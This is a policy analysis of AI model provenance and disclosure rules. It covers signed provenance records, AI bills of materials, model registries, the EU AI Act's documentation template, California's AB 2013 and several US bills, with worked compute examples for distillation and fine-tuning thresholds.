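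A digital signature solves that problem. The company keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Changing a single character of the record makes the check fail. R's record contains A's hash, and the American developer can sign a record containing the same hash, so a user can follow the signed records from the release back to the base.

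C2PA applies the system it designed for photographs to models. A fine-tuned model has two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and each can have its own hash and signed record. Large models usually come as many files, so the maker can sign a single list of every file's hash. Developers who save checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) during training can record each one as the parent of the next. That would help when a company releases several versions of a model that branch off partway through training.

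Adapters are difficult to describe in a provenance record. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and distributes separately, but it works only alongside the base model, so its hash identifies only part of what is running. C2PA allows developers to describe this arrangement either as a fine-tuned model that depends on the base or as an ensemble, in which two models produce the output together. C2PA had no guidance on representing ensembles when it wrote this, so two honest companies could describe the same system differently.

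None of this makes the statements in a record true. Suppose the French company removes T from row 2 and writes that its own engineers wrote the solutions. It signs the new record and publishes it with the release. Every hash still matches because the company hasn't changed the weights or the data, and the signature is valid because the company did sign the record.

A search for everything derived from T returns S, F, M and R if the record is honest, and nothing if it is false. With the false record, if researchers later find that T writes insecure code on certain subjects, nobody searching the records will learn that R might have the same fault. An agency that had to exclude models trained on Chinese outputs could not tell that R was one of them, and T's maker could not tell whether the company had broken its terms of use. Because of subliminal learning, reading the 38,000 solutions might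 not help either. The false record still identifies the file and shows that R descends from A and U, so it would satisfy a buyer who only asked about base models.

The company would have been easier to catch if it had deleted row 2. The solutions in row 3 would then have had no listed origin, and a program could flag any dataset without one. So a standard should require an explicit entry for every origin, even if the entry is "unknown". A company must then either admit what it would have left out or lie about it, and a court can at least punish a lie in a signed document.

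Hardware could reduce the need to trust the company's word. C2PA's format can include an attestation about the devices and software that produced a model. *Atlas* (2025) describes a prototype that combines trusted hardware, which can sign statements about the programs it runs, with transparency logs, which are public lists where entries can be added but not deleted unnoticed. Such a system might show that a certain program trained F on exactly the file S, but it couldn't show who wrote S if the company got the file from outside.

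### Bills of materials and government guidance

The two most common formats for companies' software inventories are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for models, datasets, licences and lineage. For example, CycloneDX can list a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as one of type "data", as in the mapping that a developer proposed in *Minimum Elements*. The formats let one company's software read another's inventory, but they don't settle which fields a supplier has to fill in.

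In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 "minimum elements" for an AI bill of materials, which suggests what a provenance record might contain. The elements fall into seven groups, covering the inventory document itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They add to the elements expected of any software inventory, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 list is voluntary, though it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

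The G7 list covers most of the ten fields. The "model producer" element can include every company involved in pretraining, post-training or fine-tuning, so Anysphere could have listed Moonshot there for Composer 2. Other elements cover the version, the hash and the author's signature. The dataset elements cover sources, collection methods, cleaning and labelling, and how any synthetic data was made. No element covers training compute.

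Lineage has no element of its own and shares "model description" with the model's capabilities and limitations. The predecessors of a fine-tuned or distilled model appear there only among the examples, which the group calls illustrative. The supplier of a distilled model could describe what it does well, leave out the teacher, and plausibly claim to have filled in the element. Another element records that one component is "largely derived" from another, but a supplier could argue that this doesn't apply because a student contains none of its teacher's weights.

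Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the list, arguing that elements that are explicitly not mandatory can't serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter starting list and comment on how feasible each item is. For models, they include the supplier, original maker and lineage, though they admit that lineage is hard to describe after merging or extensive retraining. For datasets, they include the name, version, licence and direct supplier, but they think the underlying sources, processing history and country of origin need more work before anyone can require them broadly.

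This matters for the proposals in Congress, because a rule about Chinese base models is more practical than a rule about Chinese data would be. A company can usually name the base model it downloaded and look up where the model's maker is based within minutes. A dataset's country of origin is much less clear and may have no single correct answer, because developers often assemble data from many countries. Teacher models fall in between, since the company that ran the queries knows which model it used but passes on only the text.

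Apache Sourcelume is an open-source project that deals with data provenance. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a format and a registry for records of where a dataset came from, who has held it and under what licence. The paper cites a 2024 audit that found licences missing for more than 70 percent of datasets on popular hosting sites. Nierbeck and Goodyear have tried the format on a Danish training corpus, working dataset by dataset through the tables its makers had published.

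A newer type of Sourcelume record, published by a model's producer, points to the records of the model's training datasets and gives the number of tokens from each. The producer must mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume does not judge whether a claim is true. Its value is that a claim in a standard form at a fixed address is easier to compare with other claims. If two companies published conflicting accounts of the same dataset, a program could find the conflict.

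A provenance record should distinguish "undisclosed" from "unknown". The French company doesn't know what is in A's training corpus, so a customer who wants to find out has to ask the American developer. If the developer refuses to say, the customer can decide whether to buy from someone else. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to document both kinds of gap. They warn that data origins will often be missing for the models most people use, because the makers treat this information as a trade secret.

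### The registry proposal of 2024

A bill of materials passes from supplier to customer, whereas *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report to their national government. It compared AI with medicines and industrial chemicals, whose makers have long had to register with the authorities. Developers would register a frontier model before deploying it, then update the entry or confirm its accuracy twice a year.

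The registry entry would include the developer's details, whether the model is open-source, its number of parameters, a high-level description of its architecture, the compute used in training and afterwards, and the amount, type and provenance of its training data. Developers would also describe their hardware, their security, the model's functions, their evaluation results and how they monitor the model after release. Developers that failed to comply would face a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover, and companies using a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered. The duty to verify would probably do more than the fines to get foreign developers to register, since a government has power over its own companies even when the developer is abroad.

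The summary of the proposal doesn't list base models or teachers as separate fields. This is because McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to anticipate dangerous capabilities, and parameters, compute and data are rough measures of capability. They set the threshold just above the best models of 2024 and would let a developer keep full entries for only the most capable members of a family. The French company's model would probably be too small to qualify, so the registry would do little to trace faults through the thousands of fine-tunes that descend from a popular open-weight model. A field for base models would be easy to add, but registering every descendant would fill the database with low-risk models, which McKernon and colleagues were trying to avoid.

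The half-yearly review has a similar limit. The developer of a closed model knows about every change it has made, although it may make several between reviews. A developer that has released its weights publicly can confirm its own file but cannot report what other people have done with their copies.

McKernon and colleagues identified early registries in several places. China had announced one for certain recommendation and content-generating algorithms in 2021, and the EU's AI Act provided for registration of high-risk systems. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The G7 has since preferred voluntary inventories, and the House committees' report of November 2026 recommends a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. Neither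 of those requires a central database, although a government could build one from the same records.

### Cost, secrecy and access

Recording your own work takes little effort if software does it as you go. *Provenance Design and Evolution in a Production ML Library*, by Pocock, Wonsil and colleagues, describes a machine-learning library that automatically gives each model a record of its data sources, the transformations applied to them and the training settings. *DLProv*, by Pina, Kunstmann and colleagues, presents provenance tools for deep-learning work from data preparation to deployment. Reconstructing a model's history afterwards takes far more effort, and may be impossible if the people who prepared the data have left or the provider has retired the teacher model.

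Unclear rules add to the cost. Friedman and Leiserson expect that without an agreed minimum, some companies will invest too little in record-keeping, others will collect data of little use, and suppliers will have to rewrite the same facts for each customer. They suggest requiring companies to keep an internal inventory now, in any form, and to use it to answer questions. A European customer worried about privacy could then ask for an assurance that a training set met certain legal standards without seeing the set. The payment card industry already has a comparable rule for software components.

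This protects secrets, but customers can ask only about risks they have thought of. A company that bought R before anyone suspected T would have had no reason to ask about T. The customer also has to trust the supplier's answer, although Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and laws against false claims offer some protection. Foley advises manufacturers to write disclosure, updates and audit rights into their contracts, along with "flow-down" terms that bind the vendor's own suppliers. A large manufacturer might get such terms from a small vendor, but a small company that buys access to a leading model probably won't.

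Developers have good commercial reasons to keep some fields private, because their data mixture and filtering methods can be very valuable to competitors. McKernon and colleagues add that published training methods could help less careful developers build dangerous models. These reasons are weak for the maker, the base model and the hash, which reveal little about technique. Secrecy about a base model mostly protects a company's image, as it did with Composer 2.

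A sensible division would therefore make the maker, base models, licences and hash public. Customers would also receive notice of modifications and answers to questions about data and teacher models, and regulators could inspect the full record, including the code and datasets. Teacher models are the difficult case because naming one in public could amount to admitting a breach of contract, which gives a company a strong motive to leave it out. The company may be more candid with a regulator, particularly one responsible for safety and not for enforcing other companies' terms of service.

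These groups don't need separate documents that might contradict each other. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the fields of the full record. The company picks a long random number $r_i$ for each field and computes

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, f_i), \qquad C = H(c_1 \,\|\, c_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, c_n),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. On the day of release it signs and publishes $C$, which reveals nothing useful about the fields. To show a customer field $i$ alone, the company hands over $f_i$, $r_i$ and the list of $c$ values, and the customer recomputes $C$. The random numbers are necessary because an outsider could otherwise hash the names of a few dozen likely teachers and see which one matched.

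With this method, the company can't rewrite the record in its favor after an accident, and a regulator can confirm that it has the same record as the customers. But if the company had already replaced T with "our own engineers" by the day of release, the regulator and the customers would all have the same false record.

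## What do laws and bills already require, and does disclosure work?

A law can require a company to keep a record, decide who may read it, and punish lies in it, but it cannot ensure that the record is true. The European Union has gone furthest. Under its rules, it asks developers of large models to name both their base models and the models that generated their synthetic training data. American laws and bills mostly concern data, safety plans and computing power, and rarely cover a model's ancestry.

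### The European rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the companies that place them on the European market, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give a shorter set of facts to companies that build the model into products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

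Under Annex XI, the minimum contents of the technical documentation include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the computing power, the energy used, and the "type and provenance" of the data, along with how the provider cleaned and selected it. The annex applies "provenance" to data but has no separate item for a base model or a teacher model, so a provider could describe its training methods in good faith without mentioning either.

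Two later documents fill most of that gap. The first is the Model Documentation Form in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in July 2025. Providers use the form to record evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash. If the model is a modification of other general-purpose models, they list those models by name and version. They also record how they obtained their data, including which models generated any synthetic data. Regulators receive much of this information only on request, and they must keep it confidential.

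The code is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with Article 53, but they can argue that another way of documenting a model is good enough.

The second document is the Commission's template for the public summary, also from July 2025, which providers must use. It has a field for the models that a new model modifies and a separate section on synthetic data. In that section, the provider states whether it generated synthetic data to train the model, or had someone do so on its behalf. The template gives distillation as an example. If so, the provider names the general-purpose models on the market that it used and gives information about any others, including its own unreleased models. A company that trained on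 answers from a commercial American model would therefore have to say so publicly.

The synthetic data section has a loophole for data that the provider did not commission. If a laboratory publishes 10,000 answers from an American model and a second company downloads them for training, the second company would list them as a public dataset. The section would not require it to identify the model that wrote the answers, although this would often be easy. A careful company would mention the model anyway, but a company that wanted to hide it could buy the data from a contractor and claim not to have asked which model wrote it.

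Some of the other answers in the summary are very coarse. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes for the amount of data, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. For data gathered from the web, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content it took from each, with a shorter list for small companies. Such a list would probably include a newspaper's domain but almost certainly not an illustrator's personal website.

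Open-source models get a partial exemption. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk". It still has to publish the training summary. This requirement matters for Chinese open-weight models, because the summary is where a developer has to publicly name its teacher models.

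### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is the main American law on training data. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, its rough size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how they cleaned it, and when they collected and first used it.

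The law sets no minimum size. Someone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer. But the documentation covers only the data that this developer used, so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can describe only its own few thousand examples. It doesn't have to name the base model. The developer must state whether it used synthetic data and may explain what the data was for, but it doesn't have to identify the model that generated the data.

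AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is a small sum for a large developer unless a court counts many violations. It would also be hard to prove that a short summary breaks the law, since the statute doesn't specify how much detail a "high-level" summary must include.

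### The House transparency bill

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in March. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. Developers would disclose a summary of their data sources and collection methods, the broad size and composition of the data, the model's intended uses and known risks, its version and an overview of past edits, test results, and the computing power used. Some of this would appear on the developer's website and on a central FTC site in machine-readable form. The FTC would keep sensitive material private.

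The bill would cover anyone who offers a foundation model with more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than $10^{26}$ operations of training compute, or high performance at tasks that could pose significant risks. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, for which existing law allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

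Unusually for an American measure, the Beyer bill addresses base models directly. If a covered model is "derived from or built upon another" covered model, its maker would have to link to the base model's disclosure page and report significant changes and retraining. A buyer could then follow the links from a model back through the models it was built on.

However, the wording has a serious flaw because it requires the link only if the base model is itself covered and its developer complies with the rules. If that developer ignores the rules, the company building on the model doesn't have to provide a link, even though this is when a buyer most needs one. The bill also exempts "fully open-source" models without defining the phrase. If it includes models that publish their weights but not their data, many popular base models, Chinese and American, would have no disclosure page to link to.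 This could be true of Composer 2's base, Kimi, which is open-weight. An easy fix would be to require companies to name every base model and link to its disclosure page where one exists.

The bill doesn't mention teachers, distillation or synthetic data. Its base model clause includes models built "through the use of an application programming interface", which more naturally describes a product that passes its users' questions to somebody else's model. A broad reading might also cover some student models, because distillers collect teachers' answers through such interfaces. A developer could mention a teacher when it summarises its data sources, but wouldn't have to.

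The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, says transparency would help detect harms, assign responsibility, and show artists what models were trained on. The data summary might help artists a little, but assigning responsibility for a fault that came from a base model or teacher model would take better information about ancestry than the bill requires.

### The FRONTIER Act

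Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must arise in certain ways, such as the model helping with a weapon or evading human control.

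The bill sets requirements by developer size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would need an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Assessors would have to be independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

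The published framework would explain how a developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model, protects its weights and responds to incidents. None of these items concerns a model's ancestry. The FRONTIER Act does cover some events after training. Theft or unauthorised modification of the weights would be a reportable incident, and publishing the weights could count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new disclosure. These duties would help investigators establish how a file got out but would provide little information about which models it was derived from.

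Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill doesn't propose using these powers over an omission from a training record.

FRONTIER also matters to provenance because of what it could mean for AB 2013. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later split into separate bills. Title I of that draft would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build models, and Congress could have renewed the suspension. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed the suspension would cover AB 2013. The draft's transparency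 framework resembled the frontier safety laws of California and New York, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Those laws cover how a company manages danger, not what it trained on, so the draft would have suspended California's data summary requirement without replacing it.

The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July is narrower, overriding state law only for three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. AB 2013 might well survive, because it is hard to tell which law is less strict when state and federal requirements cover different things.

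### The newest disclosure proposals

On 24 September, four senators, two from each party, put forward a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. The companies would disclose what data their models collect, what safeguards protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse. They would update these disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

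The bill covers both open-source and closed models, so it avoids the biggest gap in the Beyer bill. But the data a model collects is mostly information about its users, not the data it was trained on. The disclosures the sponsors have described don't include the base model or the teacher model.

A month later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). ARI had made a similar demand in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require quarterly filings on the automation of AI research, focused on auditable measures and the state of human oversight, and a notice within four business days of any material change. The filings would be confidential, and the government would publish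 only a yearly aggregate. The plan covers developers that have trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

ARI is mainly concerned that automation could speed up research until regulators can't keep pace. The filings it proposes would also record a kind of influence that the usual categories of ancestry leave out. For example, an older model might write the program that filters a new model's training data. Even if the new model shares no weights with the older one and never trains on its outputs, a mistake in the filter could affect everything the new model learns. To make such a mistake traceable, the company would need to record which model did which task, not just the share of research that AI carries out.

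This idea has spread quickly. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked bill would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also calls on Congress to require transparency about the risks of automated research.

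The CLEAR Act, a copyright bill, would impose civil penalties on companies that fail to disclose the works they used in training, according to PYMNTS. According to The Fashion Law, another copyright bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and if a developer refused to hand them over, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. This presumption would give developers a reason to produce their records without anyone having to inspect the model. Legislators could adapt it for distillation by presuming that a company used a particular teacher model if it refused to produce its records. They would need to prevent rivals from demanding records without good grounds for suspicion.

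| Measure | What a company records | Who sees it | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Training methods, data, compute; public training summary | Regulators, downstream companies and the public, in different amounts | Providers of general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of datasets | The public | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, of any size | None of its own |
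| Beyer bill | Data summary, uses, risks, edits, tests, compute | The public and the FTC | Providers of models above a threshold for use, compute or risk | Existing FTC penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, audits, incidents | The public, auditors and the Commerce Department | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties for larger ones | Civil or criminal, and suspension |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Data that models collect, safeguards | The sponsors describe disclosures that the FTC would enforce | Certain AI companies, with open or closed models | FTC enforcement |
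| ARI's plan | Automation of AI research | The government, with a public aggregate | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million a year | Government penalties and emergency orders |

The answers on ancestry differ more sharply.

| Measure | Base model | Teacher model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the template | Yes | Yes, for synthetic data the provider generated or commissioned | In force |
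| California's AB 2013 | No | No, only whether synthetic data was used | In force |
| Beyer bill | A link, if the base is covered and compliant | No | Introduced in March, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Not in the safety framework | Not in the safety framework | Introduced in July, under revision |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Not among the announced disclosures | Not among the announced disclosures | Introduced in September |
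| ARI's plan | No | Not by name | A proposal, not a bill |

The three federal bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and a possible floor vote in December. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which may help Trahan's stricter version, though President Trump could still veto it.

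### When does a modifier take on the maker's duties?

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address this with a compute test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If $C_0$ is the original training compute and $C_m$ the compute for the modification, the test is

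$$C_m > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{C_m}{C_0 + C_m} > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

So a modifier takes on the duties once its modification accounts for more than a quarter of the total compute. If it can't find out $C_0$, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model posed systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The new provider has to document only its modification, not the original training.

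Composer 2 would easily pass this test, since Cursor says its own training made up about three quarters of the compute, three times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model rather than just a coding tool, Anysphere is its provider in Europe and has to publish a summary that names Kimi as the base model. A launch that didn't disclose the base model, like the one in March, would then breach European law.

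The same test would exempt the invented French company. Fine-tuning on 38,000 programming solutions takes a minute fraction of the compute used to train a large base model, so the company would not become a provider and would not have to publish a training summary or name the Chinese model that wrote the solutions. The European rules have the best disclosure requirements about teacher models, but because of this test they apply to very few companies.

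That is deliberate, since thousands of people fine-tune models and most of them cause no trouble. But compute is a poor guide to which modifications matter, because removing a model's safeguards takes little of it. Five companies in succession could each add 30 percent of the original compute, bringing the total to two and a half times the original, and none of them would reach the one-third threshold. The Commission calls this threshold an indicative criterion, so it could treat such cases differently, and the guidelines do not bind courts.

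American bills are inconsistent about whether a developer must count the compute someone else used to train its base model. The Beyer bill counts computing "used by the entity" for the original training and later changes, so a company that builds on someone else's base model would apparently count only its own computing. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and the changes that a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model", but doesn't specify that the same developer must have done both. On one reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer and have to produce transparency reports. The bill's sponsors probably don't want that, and should say so in the text.

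### Distillation and the compute thresholds

A student can learn from a very expensive teacher and still fall below a compute threshold. Training a model with $N$ active parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, and generating a token takes about $2N$. If the student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, of which a teacher with $N_T$ parameters wrote $D_T$, its compute is approximately

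$$C_S \approx 6N_S D + 2N_T D_T.$$

Training a hypothetical teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is above every threshold discussed here. Suppose a student model with 50 billion parameters then trains on 15 trillion tokens, including 100 billion that the teacher generated. Training the student would take about $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and generating the teacher's text would add $0.2 \times 10^{24}$. This total excludes the teacher's own training, which used nearly 40 times as many operations. It is therefore less than half of $10^{25}$, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than a twentieth of the American threshold of $10^{26}$.

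The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning. This covers the small second term in the formula but not the teacher's training. The American definitions count training runs and modifications, and a student is not a modification of its teacher because it starts from different weights.

Counting all of the teacher's compute would go too far the other way. If the Shanghai researchers' fine-tune of Qwen inherited all the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, a model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples could count as a frontier model. The student learns only from a sample of the teacher's answers, and nobody knows how to convert what it learns into a number of operations.

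As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute. That threshold would exclude small projects but cover a serious attempt to copy a leading model. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's frontier law more closely. A distillation clause depends on knowing which model was distilled, so it would work best alongside a requirement that developers name the models they distill.

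Other tests can catch models that a compute threshold misses. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold, and the Beyer bill's tests for users and dangerous capabilities apply to a student model as to any other. ARI admits that compute is an imperfect proxy, and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually switch to a definition based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act is weaker here because its under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if distillation and better algorithms made models trained with much less compute just as dangerous.

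### Evidence that disclosure works

The best measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. They score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in the first edition, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to about 40 in December 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and impact of their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

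The 2024 and 2025 averages don't measure the same thing, so the fall is partly an artefact. The researchers replaced many of the indicators, made others harder, and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The results still show that voluntary openness is unreliable. In 2024 companies improved after the researchers asked them to prepare reports and told them what was missing, but a year later many of them again published little about their data.

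The index can't yet show whether mandates work. The European duties had applied for only four months when the latest scores came out, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. A better test would compare the same companies on the same questions before and after August 2026, especially questions the template covers. If scores rose on those and stayed flat on the rest, that would be decent evidence that the law led companies to publish more, though not that what they published was accurate.

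There is also little evidence on whether AB 2013 works, partly because it is unclear what counts as compliance. One company could list its datasets, another could write that it used public, licensed and user-provided data, and both could claim to have provided the "high-level summary" the law requires.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (January 2026) describes three fallacies that may cause data disclosure policies to fall short. In the first, a policy's required disclosures do not match its stated goals. In the second, nobody enforces the requirements. In the third, companies comply, but neither their practices nor the public's understanding changes.

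Some of the measures above don't fit the goals of disclosure. A box for "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" doesn't help an artist find out whether a company used her work. California asks whether a developer used synthetic data but doesn't ask for the name of the teacher model, which is needed to trace a fault from one model to its descendants. The European template does better, because a user who learned that a certain teacher wrote insecure code could search the public summaries for its name.

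Enforcement is weak under almost all of these laws and bills. AB 2013 has no auditor and no penalty of its own, and the Beyer bill relies on an agency that would usually learn of a false statement only from a whistleblower or a leak. FRONTIER would have auditors, but they would check safety frameworks, not training histories. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself if those are insufficient. It is the only regulator here that both asks about teacher models and has some means of checking the answer, but it has had its full powers for only a few months.

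The effect of disclosure on behaviour is the hardest part to predict. Cursor's use of a Chinese base model was public knowledge from March, yet the company spoke of phasing out such models only after Congress took an interest. Buyers may not have noticed, may not have cared, or may have cared but found Cursor worth using anyway. In any of these cases, a disclosure law could make the facts fully available and still have no effect on what buyers do. But regulators, researchers and journalists also read disclosures, and one person's discovery started this sequence. Disclosure can therefore work even if ordinary users never read the record, as long as somebody who can act on it does.

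### The case against mandates

The most practical objection is that companies can't disclose what they don't know, such as who or what wrote every page in a web corpus. Earlier US rules on mineral sourcing give this objection some support. After 2010, US law required companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office found that most companies that filed reports could not tell. They had to question long chains of suppliers, as the user of a much-modified model would have to.

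The comparison works better for training data than for model ancestry. A smelter mixes ores until nobody can tell them apart, and a developer mixes web pages in much the same way. But the developer still knows which base model it downloaded and which teacher models it queried. IBM's score in the transparency index also suggests that a commercial developer can disclose much more than most of its rivals do. However, IBM sells to businesses that value documented models, so it may gain more from openness than a company competing to build the most capable chatbot.

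Regulators may also lack the staff to use the reports they receive. ARI, which supports strict rules, expects that the government "probably cannot sustain the throughput" to continuously examine every developer in every area of risk. It says there is no healthy market in independent auditors yet, and would have federal examiners do all the work at first. Without enough funding, a disclosure rule could produce reports that nobody reads. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, according to Transformer.

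That is a reason to ask fewer questions, in a form that software can process. A regulator with a small staff could use a program to check that the disclosure for every covered model names a base model that exists. Reading thousands of essays on data governance would take far more work for less benefit. The Beyer bill already requires a machine-readable format for the FTC's central site.

Companies have argued in court that disclosure laws would expose their trade secrets. At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable facts about its datasets and violate its right to free speech. The law still took effect three days later. The trade secret argument has some force against requiring detailed lists of data sources, but very little against requiring the name of a base model.

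The bills handle trade secrets differently. The Beyer bill lets a company redact material to protect security, public safety or compliance with federal law, if it briefly justifies each redaction. Trade secrets aren't a listed ground, so protecting them depends on the FTC accepting summaries too general to reveal them. Under FRONTIER, assessment reports go to the government, and the bill calls for procedures to protect trade secrets in them. Confidential filing is a reasonable way to keep this information from competitors, but an outside researcher who knows about a fault in a teacher model then can't find the student models that may share it.

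The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued repeatedly that rules designed for the largest developers fall hardest on start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech" and which can't afford the lawyers that the largest companies employ. The firm has an obvious interest, since it makes money when the start-ups it backs grow quickly. It also invested in Anysphere, which would have had to reveal an unflattering fact under a rule about base models. But the point about fixed costs is sound, because a week of legal work takes a much larger share of the budget at a company with eight employees than at Google.

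Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small companies or easing their duties. FRONTIER reserves its heavier duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion over three years, and the Beyer bill gives newly covered small businesses templates, help from the FTC and three months without penalties. Large developers have often asked for federal rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the industry wants one guideline in place of several state laws, and Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. Their agreement makes a law more likely, but the proposed disclosures may also place little burden on large developers.

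Exempting small companies would leave gaps in provenance records, because small companies make most derivative models and the chain breaks wherever a record is missing. Sparing small companies and keeping the records complete conflict less if the law separates the simple duties from the expensive ones. Naming the base model, its version and any commissioned teacher model takes minutes and doesn't require a lawyer, so a law could require it of everyone who distributes a model commercially. Expensive duties, such as data summaries and audits, could apply only to the few companies that can afford them. AB 2013 does the opposite, requiring every developer, however small, to summarise its training data but not to name its base model.

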